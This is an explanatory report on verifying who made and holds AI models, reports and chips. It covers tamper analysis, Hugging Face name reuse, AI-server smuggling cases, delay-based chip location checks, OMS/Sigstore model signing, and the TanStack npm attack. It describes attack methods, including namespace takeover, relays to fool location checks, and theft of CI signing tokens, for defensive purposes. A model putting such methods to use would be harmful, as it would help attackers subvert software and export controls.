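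### Tamper opportunities and minimal tamper strategies

The study generalises these examples by defining a "tamper opportunity" as any step after a measurement that the result can reach without being signed at a place other than the step's own. When the step passes the result from one place to another, a signature from either place leaves the opportunity open.

A short calculation finds the places that can tamper with the result. It starts with the set of all places, and each signature on the result removes every place except the signer. With no signatures, every place can alter the result. After kernelspace signs, only kernelspace can. If userspace then signs as well, the set is empty, because neither place can replace the other's signature.

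The calculation also shows why a signature from the suspect's own place gives no protection. If only userspace signs the finding, the set still contains userspace, where the virus checker runs. The virus checker can alter the finding and have userspace sign the altered version. Similarly, if every administrator at the cloud host can use the key that signs the access log, the one who took the weights can delete the entry and sign the log again.

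An attacker has to alter every copy of a finding that reaches the appraiser. A "tamper strategy" is a set of tamper opportunities that covers every route from the measurement to the appraiser, and it is minimal if removing any opportunity would leave a route uncovered. Altering the finding at the virus checker is enough if no other program carries it, but if a second copy goes through the inventory program, tampering at both programs is a minimal strategy.

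But a design can have several minimal strategies, and some require the attacker to corrupt more steps than others. In the two-copy example, the device bundles both copies before sending them. The copies are unsigned at that step, so an attacker who controls it can alter both, which makes corrupting that step alone a minimal strategy too. Birch would likewise gain little by sending its unsigned report to two departments at Alder if both forwarded it to the regulator through the same compliance officer.

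The study distinguishes tampering, which happens after the measurement, from forgery, in which a corrupt kernel program reports a good result for a bad program. It leaves forgery to earlier research. In the terms used for Birch's report, what the study calls forgery would be a false attestation, not a forged one, because the corrupt kernel program did make it. Protecting the evidence in transit does not address this problem.

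Signatures also cannot prevent all tampering, however they are arranged. Until a measurement result is first signed, other components in the place where it was taken can alter it. The study proves that there is some way to tamper with every measurement result, except in the unusual case where the measurement is the final step and nothing handles the result afterwards. At best, signatures can confine tampering to the place of the measurement, and the study gives a procedure that does this by adding a signature, where needed, before evidence moves from one place to another. Applied to the simplest design, the procedure produces the signed one. The researchers checked their results with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

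Birch takes its measurements in its own laboratory. Once Birch has signed the results, Alder cannot change them unnoticed, but a Birch employee with access to the raw results and the signing key still can.

### Abandoned model names

A model's name can pass to a new holder, just as its file can. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, a model's full name combines the publishing account's name with the model's own. Developers put this full name in their software, which then downloads the model automatically. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that after an owner deleted an account, anyone could register its name. The new holder could then publish a different model under the old full name, and software set to download the original would receive the replacement.

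If the owner deleted the account, users would probably notice because the model would stop loading. A transfer was more dangerous because the model kept loading. When one company bought another and moved the acquired company's models to a new account, Hugging Face redirected requests from the old name to the new one. If the buyer then deleted the old account and a stranger registered its name, the redirection ended and users received the stranger's model without any interruption.

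Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on two large cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI still offered several models whose publishers no longer existed on Hugging Face, with a tick to show that Google had verified that they would run. The researchers took over one of these publishers' names and published their own model under it. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the container it ran in, which had limited reach. They gained similar access on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, and removed their code after each demonstration. They also found thousands of open-source projects that relied on names a stranger could take over.

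A takeover can make a custody record wrong without anyone editing it. If a hospital's record identifies its diagnostic model only by name, the name stays correct after the takeover, but the record now attributes the model to the wrong author. Google's tick became a misapplied attestation in the same way, because it described a model that was no longer there.

After Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose publishers had disappeared, and it now blocks their deployment. When the research was published that September, anyone who fetched models by name alone was still at risk. Developers can protect themselves by specifying an exact version or by keeping a checked copy in storage they control. The hospital could also record the model's digest, which a replacement would not match.

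*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) describes a related gap in software distribution, where an installed package usually contains no cryptographic proof of which registry, or download site, supplied it. An attacker can exploit this by putting a package on a public registry under the same name as a company's private package. McCann proposes that the publisher sign each package and the registry add its own signature on publication, so that there are separate claims about who made the package and who distributed it. The user's software would also hold a list of which registry may supply which package names.

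This would stop a package from the wrong registry. An abandoned package name is harder to protect, because its new holder publishes through the right registry, which would validly sign the replacement. Protection then depends on the publisher's key. Software that has stored the earlier publisher's key can raise an alarm when a different one appears, but a first-time user has no earlier key for comparison.

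### AI chips with false papers

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert AI servers to China using false records. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the allegations but does not name the manufacturer. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) links all three to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a sales manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was a contractor. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three.

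According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. The defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly prepared false documents naming the buyer as the end user. A logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes before they went on to China without a licence. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China this way between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

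Many of the ordinary trade papers could have been accurate. The buyer did order and receive the servers, so a purchase order or delivery note could be right about ownership, and about possession on the day of delivery. The alleged lie was about who would end up with the servers. A custody record that stopped at the Southeast Asian buyer would have left out any later transfer.

The manufacturer's compliance staff audited the warehouses, including in August 2025. The defendants allegedly prepared for these audits by setting out thousands of "dummy" servers, which looked like the real ones but did not work. Before a later inspection by the US Department of Commerce, Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, which they then attached to dummy servers and their boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them doing this.

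AsiaOne reported that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Liaw denies the charges, Constantin reported in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Sun's plea does not prove the allegations against Liaw or Chang.

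In December 2025, the US Department of Justice announced in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others used shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and their recipients to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 AI chips.

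Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, over the scheme. They allege that people working for him removed Nvidia's labels in US warehouses and replaced them with labels for SANDKYAN, an invented company. The export papers allegedly described the chips as generic computer parts. The false label concerned authorship, because it hid who had made the chips.

### What a key inside the chip adds

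Stickers are a poor way to identify servers because they can be removed with a hair dryer. Modern AI chips each contain a unique cryptographic key that they can use to prove their identity, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) explains. An auditor could send each chip in the warehouse a new random number, receive a signature on it, and check the signature against the manufacturer's list of public keys. The dummy servers would have failed this test even with convincing labels.

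The key identifies the chip but doesn't show where it is. A smuggler could fit a dummy server with a small computer that forwards the auditor's random number over the internet to the real chip in China. The real chip would return a valid signature, and the small computer would pass it to the auditor. To detect this, the auditor also has to check how long the answer took.

### How a timed reply limits a chip's location

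In a delay-based location check, a trusted computer at a known position, called a landmark server, sends a random number to the chip and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond (a thousandth of a second). Because the exchange is a round trip, the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond of delay.

Suppose an export licence says a chip is in Singapore, and a landmark server there receives the chip's reply after 8 milliseconds. The chip must be within 8 × 150 = 1,200 kilometres of the server. Guangzhou, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres away, so the chip is not there. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the limit is 6,000 kilometres and the chip could be in either city.

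A quick reply is strong evidence that a chip is near, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that whoever runs the machine can deliberately add delay. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists indirect routes and congestion among the reasons delay gives only a rough distance, and suggests combining measurements from several landmark servers. Satellite links are another possibility, but the chips' owners or users would probably have to install antennas.

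A location check has to verify the chip's identity as well as time its response. If the landmark server times only the response from a network address, a smuggler can leave a relay in Singapore to answer quickly for a chip in China. If the answer must contain a signature that only the chip can make, the relay has to wait for the chip to sign, and the delay shows that the chip is farther away. This fails if the smuggler extracts the signing key.

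*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes a method that does not depend on the manufacturer's keys. It measures small differences in delay among a chip's processing units and ties the reply to the resulting pattern, which a relay does not reproduce. In one test, the method used 167 landmark servers to place an older Nvidia V100 chip within 270 kilometres of its declared site, and it rejected all 11 decoys. Another test located a newer B200 to within 44 kilometres. Either result would be accurate enough to show whether a chip was in Singapore or Guangzhou, but not which Singapore warehouse it was in.

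Even such rough checks are better than relying on a chip to report its own position. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) judges a timed challenge harder to fake than reported GPS coordinates, radio tags or internet addresses, and suggests using it to support an audited register of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Brass and Aarne's estimate that this would take several dozen landmark servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. It considers software-based checks feasible in the near term, but says that highly tamper-resistant versions built into the hardware still need research.

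### Inspections, seals and the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use a mechanism to detect diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and in November the Senate was considering it and two other chip-security bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals among the permitted mechanisms.

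The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposes the bill and has called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* provides firmer evidence. It reports that a basic delay-based check has already worked on H100 chips and that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing one. The industry's objection is therefore weak if only a rough check is required, though it is stronger if the check must withstand a determined owner's attempts to defeat it.

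The Super Micro defendants allegedly evaded checks like the weaker options in the bill. A company attestation would have been one more false document from the buyer, and the manufacturer did inspect the warehouse. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the indictment supports the point, because it describes Sun preparing the dummy servers before the Commerce inspectors arrived. An unannounced visit would have given him less time, and a test of the chips' keys would not have relied on the labels.

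Seals address a different risk, that someone opens a genuine server and removes the chips. A tamper-evident seal is a numbered tag or film that should break visibly when the case is opened. An inspector checks that it is intact and that its number matches the record. Who can replace the seal matters as much as who can sign a log. If the warehouse keeps blank seals and a label printer, staff could open the case and fit a new seal with the same number, so an intact seal doesn't prove that the case stayed closed. Even a perfect seal doesn't show where the server is, since a smuggler can ship the whole case unopened.

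A signed custody record can't show that hardware is still where the record says it is. If a warehouse manager in Singapore signs a note saying that a server arrived on 24 March, the signature will still verify after the server has been removed. A chip's own timed reply to a location check is better evidence, but only of where the chip was at that moment. The regulator therefore has to repeat the check and decide what to do when no reply comes. A chip that has stopped replying may be on its way to China, or it may be broken, disconnected or switched off for repairs.

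Knowing who possesses a chip also does not establish who controls it. The owner of a chip in Singapore can rent it over the internet to a company in China that could not legally have bought it. The chip would pass every location check, but a record naming its owner as the end user would be wrong.

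## How signatures bind an artifact to an identity

The regulator relies on two links when it checks the signature on Birch's report. The signature ties the report's digest to a private key, and something else, such as a certificate, ties that key to Birch's name. Both links have to hold, and the signed text has to be specific enough that Alder cannot reuse it for another purpose.

### What signatures and hash functions promise

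Cryptographers define the security of a signature scheme through a game. An attacker receives the public key and may ask the signer to sign any messages the attacker chooses. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on a message the signer never signed. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning, a property called existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack. The game lets the attacker choose messages because real signers sign many things at other people's request. Even if Alder commissioned a hundred reports from Birch and influenced the wording of each, it must not be able to forge Birch's signature on another report.

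The toy RSA key from the Alder case fails this test. Birch's public key is (3, 235), and its signatures on the digests 2 and 3 are 68 and 122. Multiplying 68 by 122 and dividing by 235 leaves a remainder of 71. Cubing 71 and dividing by 235 leaves 6, so 71 is a valid signature on the digest 6, although Birch never made it. The same forgery works on full-sized RSA numbers, so real schemes place the digest in a longer pattern before applying the private key. The product of two such numbers almost never fits the pattern.

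Because the signer signs a digest and not the whole file, the hash function must also be collision resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest. If Alder could find such a pair, it might prepare a safe model and a dangerous one that shared a digest, give Birch the safe one, and sell the dangerous one with Birch's report. The toy hash is not collision resistant, since moving the first letter back two places and the second forward one leaves the digest unchanged, so OAK and MBK both give 50.

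Collisions are easier to find than a match for one particular file, because the attacker can choose both inputs. With the toy's hundred possible digests, an attacker needs about 69 random words for an even chance of matching a given digest, but only 13 for a better than even chance that two of them match each other. For SHA-256, finding a collision takes roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts instead of the 2²⁵⁶ needed to match a given digest, which is still far from feasible.

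Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proved that successfully tampering with a signed audit record requires either forging a signature or finding a hash collision. Each record describes an event by a fixed number of digests, with one signature over all of them. Suppose someone presents a record that verifies for an event the signer never recorded. If its digests match those in a genuine record, two different inputs share a digest, which is a collision. If they match no genuine record, someone has forged a signature. The chance of successful tampering is therefore at most the chance of a forgery plus *k* times the chance of finding a collision, where *k* is the number of digests in the record.

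The proof assumes that any two different events differ in at least one recorded detail. If Birch's record omits whether the safety filter was on, a test with the filter and a test without it can produce the same record. The same signature is then valid for both tests, without anyone breaking the cryptography.

### Signing a model of several files

Along with weights, a model release usually includes other files, such as settings, a tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model reads) and a template that lays out conversations. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) noted that nothing on public model sites showed whether an upload matched what its developer had trained. It announced signing software from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The software's format became the specification described in *An Introduction to the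 OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose Alder's release consists of its four weight files and a settings file that turns on a safety filter. In the toy version, the weight files contain the words OAK, ELM, ASH and PINE, and the settings file contains ON. Alder signs the release in five steps:

1. Alder computes a digest of each file. The results are 50, 68, 63, 96 and 43.
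2. It lists the file names and digests in a manifest and computes a single root digest for the whole list. The toy multiplies each digest by its position and adds the results: 50 + 136 + 189 + 384 + 215 = 974. The last two digits give a root digest of 74.
3. It puts this information into an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software. The statement has a subject (the artifact), a predicate type (the kind of claim) and a predicate (the details).
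4. It signs the statement. Alder's public key is (3, 187) and its private key is 27. Raising 74 to the power 27 and dividing by 187 leaves 90, which is the signature. The toy signs only the root digest, while real software signs the whole statement.
5. It saves the statement, the signature and the material needed to check them in a bundle. The bundle is "detached", meaning that it is a separate file, so Alder doesn't have to change the model's own format.

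According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, software matches a subject purely by its digest. The name is only a label, so giving a different model the same name would not help a forger. Descriptions of OMS differ on where the file list goes. In the project discussion *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, ralphbean gives the root digest as the subject, while the software's own page, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), describes the subjects as a list of files and digests. The signature covers every file's digest in either arrangement.

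Alder could sign each file separately, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users could then mix signed files that were never meant to go together. For example, January's settings and March's weights would both verify. Signing only the weights is also risky. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through templates and other unsigned files. Signing the whole release, and verifying it when the model runs, prevents that attack.

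To verify Alder's release, the regulator's software first checks the signature. It cubes 90 to get 729,000, divides by 187 and gets a remainder of 74, which matches the root digest in the statement. Then it recomputes the digest of every file and compares the results with the signed list.

Now suppose the cloud host changes the settings file from ON to OFF. The file's digest rises from 43 to 45, and the root digest becomes 84. The host has three ways to present the altered release:

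| What the host does | Signature check | File check | Signer's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only the settings file | Passes | Fails: the digest is 45, but the list gives 43 | Alder |
| Also puts the new digests in the statement | Fails: the signature gives 74, not 84 | Passes | Alder |
| Also signs the new statement with its own key | Passes with the host's key | Passes | The host |

The last attempt succeeds unless the regulator insists on Alder's name. Red Hat demonstrated the first kind of change by deleting a settings file from a signed IBM model. The tool reported a "Signature mismatch", although the signature was intact and only the files had changed.

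A signature protects a model only after it is signed. Google (2025) says users can trust a signed model provided nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that an insider could alter a model between training and publication. It recommends signing files as soon as possible after they are created and verifying them again just before loading.

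### How a key gets a name

The numbers (3, 187) are no use to the regulator until it knows they are Alder's public key. OMS supports several ways to link a key to its owner, and each requires the verifier to trust different people.

In the simplest arrangement, a bare key, the developer Alder gives its public key directly to the regulator, perhaps at a meeting. The regulator doesn't depend on any outside authority, but it has to trust the channel that delivered the key. The regulator also relies on Alder to keep the private key safe for years and report any theft. A regulator dealing with 500 developers would have to maintain 500 such arrangements.

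With an organisation's certificate, the regulator needs to hold only the public key of a certificate authority, which vouches for the keys of many developers, but it must trust the authority to check names properly. OMS also accepts self-signed certificates, in which Alder vouches for its own key, but these give no more independent evidence of the name than a bare key does.

The source of the certificate also matters. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate from the company's catalogue. Someone who took over the catalogue could replace all three, and only customers who had already saved the genuine certificate would notice.

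Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids long-lived keys by relying on an ordinary login. Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* explains the process, which would work like this for Alder:

1. An Alder employee logs in with a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The provider issues a signed token that identifies the account, for example by its email address.
2. The signing software generates a new key pair. It sends the token and the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, with a short signed message proving that it holds the private key.
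3. Fulcio checks the provider's signature on the token and the software's signature on the message.
4. Fulcio issues a certificate containing the public key, the account's identity and the login provider.
5. The software signs the model, records the signature in a public log and can then discard the private key.

The certificate is valid for only 10 minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*. A regulator can still verify the signature years later, because the log's timestamp shows that Alder signed within those 10 minutes. Automated systems can sign the same way under their own identities, so the certificate can name the program that trained the model instead of an employee.

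PyPI, the main public site for Python software, describes this method in its *Security model* as a trade-off between usability and trust. Alder no longer has to protect a key for years, but the regulator has to trust Fulcio.

| Method | Who connects the key to the name | Whom or what the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | Alder | The channel that delivered the key, and Alder's long-term protection of the private key |
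| Organisation's certificate | A certificate authority | The authority's checks, and Alder's long-term protection of the private key |
| Sigstore | The login provider and Fulcio | The provider, Fulcio, the public log, and the security of Alder's account when it signed |

With Sigstore, someone who takes over one Alder account can sign as that account. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, someone who controls the login provider can sign as any of its users, and someone who controls Fulcio can sign as anyone. When everything works, a signature establishes that the signer logged in under the named identity at that time, but not that the signer was the account's rightful owner.

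None of the three methods proves who made a model. Llama 3.1, which Meta developed, has a "Signed" badge in NVIDIA's catalogue. The signature shows that NVIDIA published the files, but customers have to trust NVIDIA's claim that they came from Meta. Similarly, someone who steals Alder's weights can leave out Alder's detached bundle and sign the files under another name, and the new signature will verify.

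### Why the verifier must name the signer

Anyone can open an account with Google or GitHub and obtain a Sigstore certificate for it. Alder could register an email address that resembles Birch's, log in and sign an invented report. The signature would verify and the certificate would be genuine, because Alder controls that address. A regulator that accepted any valid signature would accept the forged report.

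The regulator therefore has to decide in advance whose signature it will accept. Sigstore advises verifiers to specify the identity, the login provider and the Sigstore service they expect. The service matters because anyone can set one up, and a careless or dishonest operator could issue certificates without checking the logins.

Sigstore's software is designed to make this step hard to skip. Its signing tool for models has default settings for signing but none for verification, because its developers cannot know in advance which signer a user expects. A programmer using Sigstore's library for the Go programming language normally supplies both the expected digest and the expected identity. To omit either, the programmer must select an option with "Unsafe" in its name.

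The regulator also needs a reliable source for the expected name. If it copies Birch's address from Alder's covering letter, Alder can supply the lookalike address. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* recommends that signers publish their identities in a place that only trusted people can edit. The Python Software Foundation, for example, publishes a table of its releases with each release manager's email address and login provider. An accreditation body could publish a similar table for evaluators.

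Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, observes that a check of the signer alone will pass anything the signer has ever signed. Someone who controls the storage could replace Alder's current model with last year's, whose weaknesses are well known, or with a different Alder model. Kliukovkin's proposed check therefore also requires the expected model name and, where available, the version. If customers verify the files, CoSAI is fair to write that signing "completely eliminated" the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, but the distributor can still deliver the wrong signed model.

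### What Birch's report must contain

The same problem affects reports. In a substitution, someone presents a genuine signature with an artifact or claim the signer didn't have in mind. In a replay, someone reuses a genuine signed statement on an occasion it wasn't made for. Both work because the signature is valid, so Birch has to prevent them through what it signs.

Birch can write its report as an in-toto statement, with the model's root digest as the subject and the test results in the predicate. ralphbean describes a company's quality team publishing signed test results in this way. Birch's signed content might read: "Model with root digest 74; cyberattack test, version 3; safety filter on; tested 5 to 19 March, signed 20 March; for the regulator; challenge 5814; result: pass." Leaving out any of these details would give Alder an opportunity:

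| Missing detail | What Alder could do with the genuine report |
|---|---|
| Model digest | Present it with the weights that Alder trained further on 21 March |
| Test version | Pass off a result from an easier, withdrawn version as a result from the current one |
| Configuration | Sell the model without the filter that was on during the tests |
| Time | Present it two years later, when users have found ways around the safeguards |
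| Intended recipient | Give the regulator a report that Birch wrote for a customer with a lower threshold |
| Challenge | Answer a new demand for testing with the old report |

The configuration is still needed alongside the model digest. In the toy release, the root digest covers the filter setting because one of the signed files contains it, but a real host might run the filter as a separate program outside the release, where the digest would not cover it.

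The challenge is a new random number from the regulator, like the one an auditor can send to a chip. It must be part of the content that Birch signs, so Alder cannot supply it separately in a covering letter.

A challenge shows that the signature is recent, but the tests could still be old. If the regulator ordered new tests in October, Birch could attach the regulator's new challenge number to results from March. The report should therefore give the test dates separately. The regulator could also have Birch use the number to select the test questions, so anyone repeating the evaluation could check whether Birch had used the right ones.

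The recipient's name matters even when the regulator has issued a challenge. Alder could take the regulator's number to Birch and ask for a quick, informal assessment that includes the number and is meant for an investor. If Birch signs the assessment without naming the investor, Alder can give it to the regulator as the answer to the challenge. The regulator will reject the assessment if it names the investor.

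Naming a recipient in a report makes it less useful to everyone else. Birch can solve this by signing a general report once, then signing a short statement for each recipient containing the report's digest and that recipient's challenge.

Birch's report also has to stay separate from Alder's signature on the model. In another project discussion, *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argues that a model's signature should not cover other parties' attestations, which accumulate over the model's life. If the signature covered a file that collects them, every addition would make verification fail. But keeping them separate lets Alder delete an unfavourable attestation without causing any check to fail. ralphbean proposes that verifiers require particular kinds of attestation from particular signers. This would expose a missing report from Birch, but not evaluations that Alder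 kept secret.

### When customers run a converted copy

Many people run a quantised copy of a model instead of the files its developer signed. Quantising stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer, and it changes every digest. People other than the developer often make these copies. If the cloud host serves a quantised copy of Alder's model, no digest in Birch's report will match it.

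The person who makes the copy can sign it, but that signature shows only who released it. Liu and Tsai point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) that a dishonest converter could also put a valid signature on a tampered copy. To show that the copy came from Alder's weights, someone has to repeat the conversion and check that the result is identical.

Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of quantised models on Hugging Face in August 2026. By a generous count, the original weights and any calibration data used in the conversion were publicly available for 148 of them. None recorded the environment in which the converter built the software, such as the compiler settings, so none disclosed enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion under the study's rules.

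Using the information on the models' public description pages, the researchers tried to reproduce eight files from four collections and succeeded with only one. They then filled in two small missing details. They copied the exact precision of each part of the model from the published files, and they used a suitable compiler setting, which affects how the computer rounds numbers. This reproduced seven of the eight files exactly on one common type of processor. But the calibration data has to come from the original converter. When the researchers recalculated it for one model from the same text, 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights were different.

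The failures therefore come mostly from poor record-keeping. A converter could sign a list of every input and setting, and anyone could then repeat the conversion. But an exact match would show only that the converter did the conversion as recorded. If the original weights contained a hidden weakness, the copy would contain it too. For Alder's regulator, the simplest solution is for Birch to test the quantised copy directly and put that copy's digest in the report.

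### Who signs models, and who checks

Some large publishers now sign their models. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog. IBM signs its Granite models. Its *Signature verification* lists the email address and login provider users should expect, but still describes the feature as experimental.

The large public sites are behind in adopting signing. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the model-signing software, described built-in signing and verification only as a possibility for Kaggle and Hugging Face. According to ralphbean's discussion, Hugging Face did not yet sign the files it received, although the OMS project hoped to arrange this. Developers can still upload their own signature bundles alongside their models, as IBM does. Kaggle does not appear to have announced signing of its own.

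Signature checking lags further behind. In July 2026, Kliukovkin reported real adoption of signing among publishers, but said that the systems that download and run models still left verification to their operators. Sigstore offers a tool that checks signatures before a model starts on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers. According to Kliukovkin, the tool checks only the workloads that operators have marked for it. His proposal to build verification into KServe, a platform for running models on Kubernetes, was still under review.

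Speed is not a good reason to skip the file check. Kliukovkin measured how long it takes to compute digests for a 140-gigabyte model, about the size of one with 70 billion parameters. Computing them during the download added less than 0.1 percent to the time, compared with 53 percent when done afterwards, because the computer then had to read the whole model from disk again. He did not measure the time needed to check the signature itself, which doesn't grow with the size of the model.

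CoSAI divides model signing into three levels of maturity:

1. **Basic artifact integrity.** A signature ties the model's contents to the identity of its creator.
2. **Signature chaining and lineage.** Linked signatures connect the model to the datasets and earlier models it came from.
3. **Structured attestations and policy.** Signed statements describe how the developer built the model, how it performs and which rules it meets, and software enforces an organisation's requirements automatically.

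CoSAI recommends OMS for this work. Employees of Google and NVIDIA, which helped create OMS, were among the editors of CoSAI's paper, so the recommendation is not independent.

The signatures from NVIDIA and IBM are at the first level. They would let a customer detect altered files, but Alder's regulator needs more. At the second level, Alder would sign a statement connecting the weights it stored on 21 March to the earlier weights. That statement would reveal the extra day of training if Alder reported it honestly. At the third level, the regulator's software could reject any model without a current pass from Birch.

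CoSAI says that once consumers trust a signer and the signature is valid, they "can believe the information contained in the attestation". This makes the decision to trust the signer very important. If a claim turns out to be false, CoSAI's remedy is to trust that signer less in future, but the regulator may already have approved the model by then.

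## Stolen signing identities and weakened algorithms

Even if the regulator has good reason to trust Birch, someone else may be able to sign as Birch. An attacker can steal Birch's private key. An attacker can also take over a process that can sign for Birch, such as an automated system that publishes its reports, without holding a long-term key. Or an attacker can break the signature algorithm and calculate the private key from the public one. The signature verifies in all three cases, but the damage and the remedy differ.

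| Method | What Birch might notice | Which signatures become doubtful | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the key | A missing laptop, a strange login or nothing | Those made with that key since the theft | Revoke the key |
| Taking over the signing process | A report or release that nobody planned | Those the process made while the intruder controlled it | Isolate the process and withdraw what it signed |
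| Breaking the algorithm | Nothing | Those of every signer who used the algorithm | Change the algorithm and protect old records with new timestamps |

### How attackers published malware as TanStack

The open-source project TanStack publishes components for building websites on npm, the main public site for JavaScript packages. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files across 42 TanStack packages in six minutes. At least one of those packages has more than 12 million downloads a week, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*.

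The attackers did not need a long-term key. TanStack releases its packages through an automated build service on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. During a release, the service receives a short-lived login token, which it can exchange for a Sigstore certificate, much as an Alder employee would after logging in.

According to SLSA, the project behind a widely used standard for software provenance, the attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code from outside, and a badly configured check ran their code with TanStack's own permissions. The code altered files in a shared cache that the release build later reused. During the release, the altered files copied the login token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish the malicious packages.

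Each malicious package carried a valid provenance attestation that correctly named the build service, the source repository and the release procedure, although TanStack's maintainers had never approved the package. A customer who required TanStack as the signer would still have installed the malware.

The malware searched for credentials on machines used to build and release software. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the automation company UiPath and the French language model developer Mistral AI. Infosecurity Magazine lists version 2.4.6 of Mistral's Python package among the compromised releases. An AI developer that installed one of these packages could have lost the credentials it uses to publish its own models, so taking over one signing process could lead to the theft of keys elsewhere.

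### Did the packages have Level 3 provenance?

The security company StepSecurity said the malicious packages carried valid "SLSA Build Level 3" attestations, and several reports repeated this description. The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but the build service did not meet Level 3.

SLSA's levels describe how well a build service protects the provenance it produces. At Level 2, the build runs on a hosted service that authenticates the provenance. This is enough to expose an impostor who registers a similar package name, because they cannot produce provenance from the genuine source repository. npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2.

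Level 3 adds isolation, which SLSA defines through rules that include these:

- One build must not be able to put false entries in a cache that another build uses.
- A build must not be able to reach the service's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance.
- One build must not be able to remain in, or influence, the environment of a later build.

The TanStack attack violated all three. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but its reply is convincing because anyone can compare the published rules with the published account of the attack. StepSecurity's more general point is also correct, and SLSA accepts it. Provenance identifies the process that made a package but doesn't show that the process behaved as its owner intended.

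Isolation would have kept the altered files out of the release build and the signing identity out of reach of any malicious code that entered the build another way. It would not have fixed the misconfigured check that let the attackers in. That check is outside SLSA's scope, and attackers could also use it to steal other credentials.

A Level 3 service can also produce accurate provenance for a harmful artifact. If an Alder employee adds poisoned examples to the training data, an isolated system will train the model as instructed and correctly record the data's digest. The regulator would learn which dataset Alder used, but somebody would still have to examine the data.

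Even when builds are isolated, customers still have to trust someone. To reach Level 3 on GitHub, developers currently have to use a shared build procedure instead of writing their own, so customers rely less on each developer and more on whoever controls that procedure. A regulator that sees "Level 3" on a document should therefore ask which service ran the build and who checked that it met the rules.

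Other evidence could have exposed the TanStack attack sooner. The release's own tests detected a problem, and both runs that published malware were recorded as failures. Ordinary tools for verifying SLSA provenance don't check whether a run succeeded. According to SLSA, an alarm for packages published during failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes. Independently rebuilding the packages could also have shown that the published files did not match the source.

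### How revocation works

Revocation is a notice that relying parties should stop trusting a key or certificate. The certificate's issuer usually publishes the notice, and the relying party's software checks for it by downloading a list or asking the issuer. A signature from a revoked key still verifies mathematically, so a regulator that checks only the signature will accept it.

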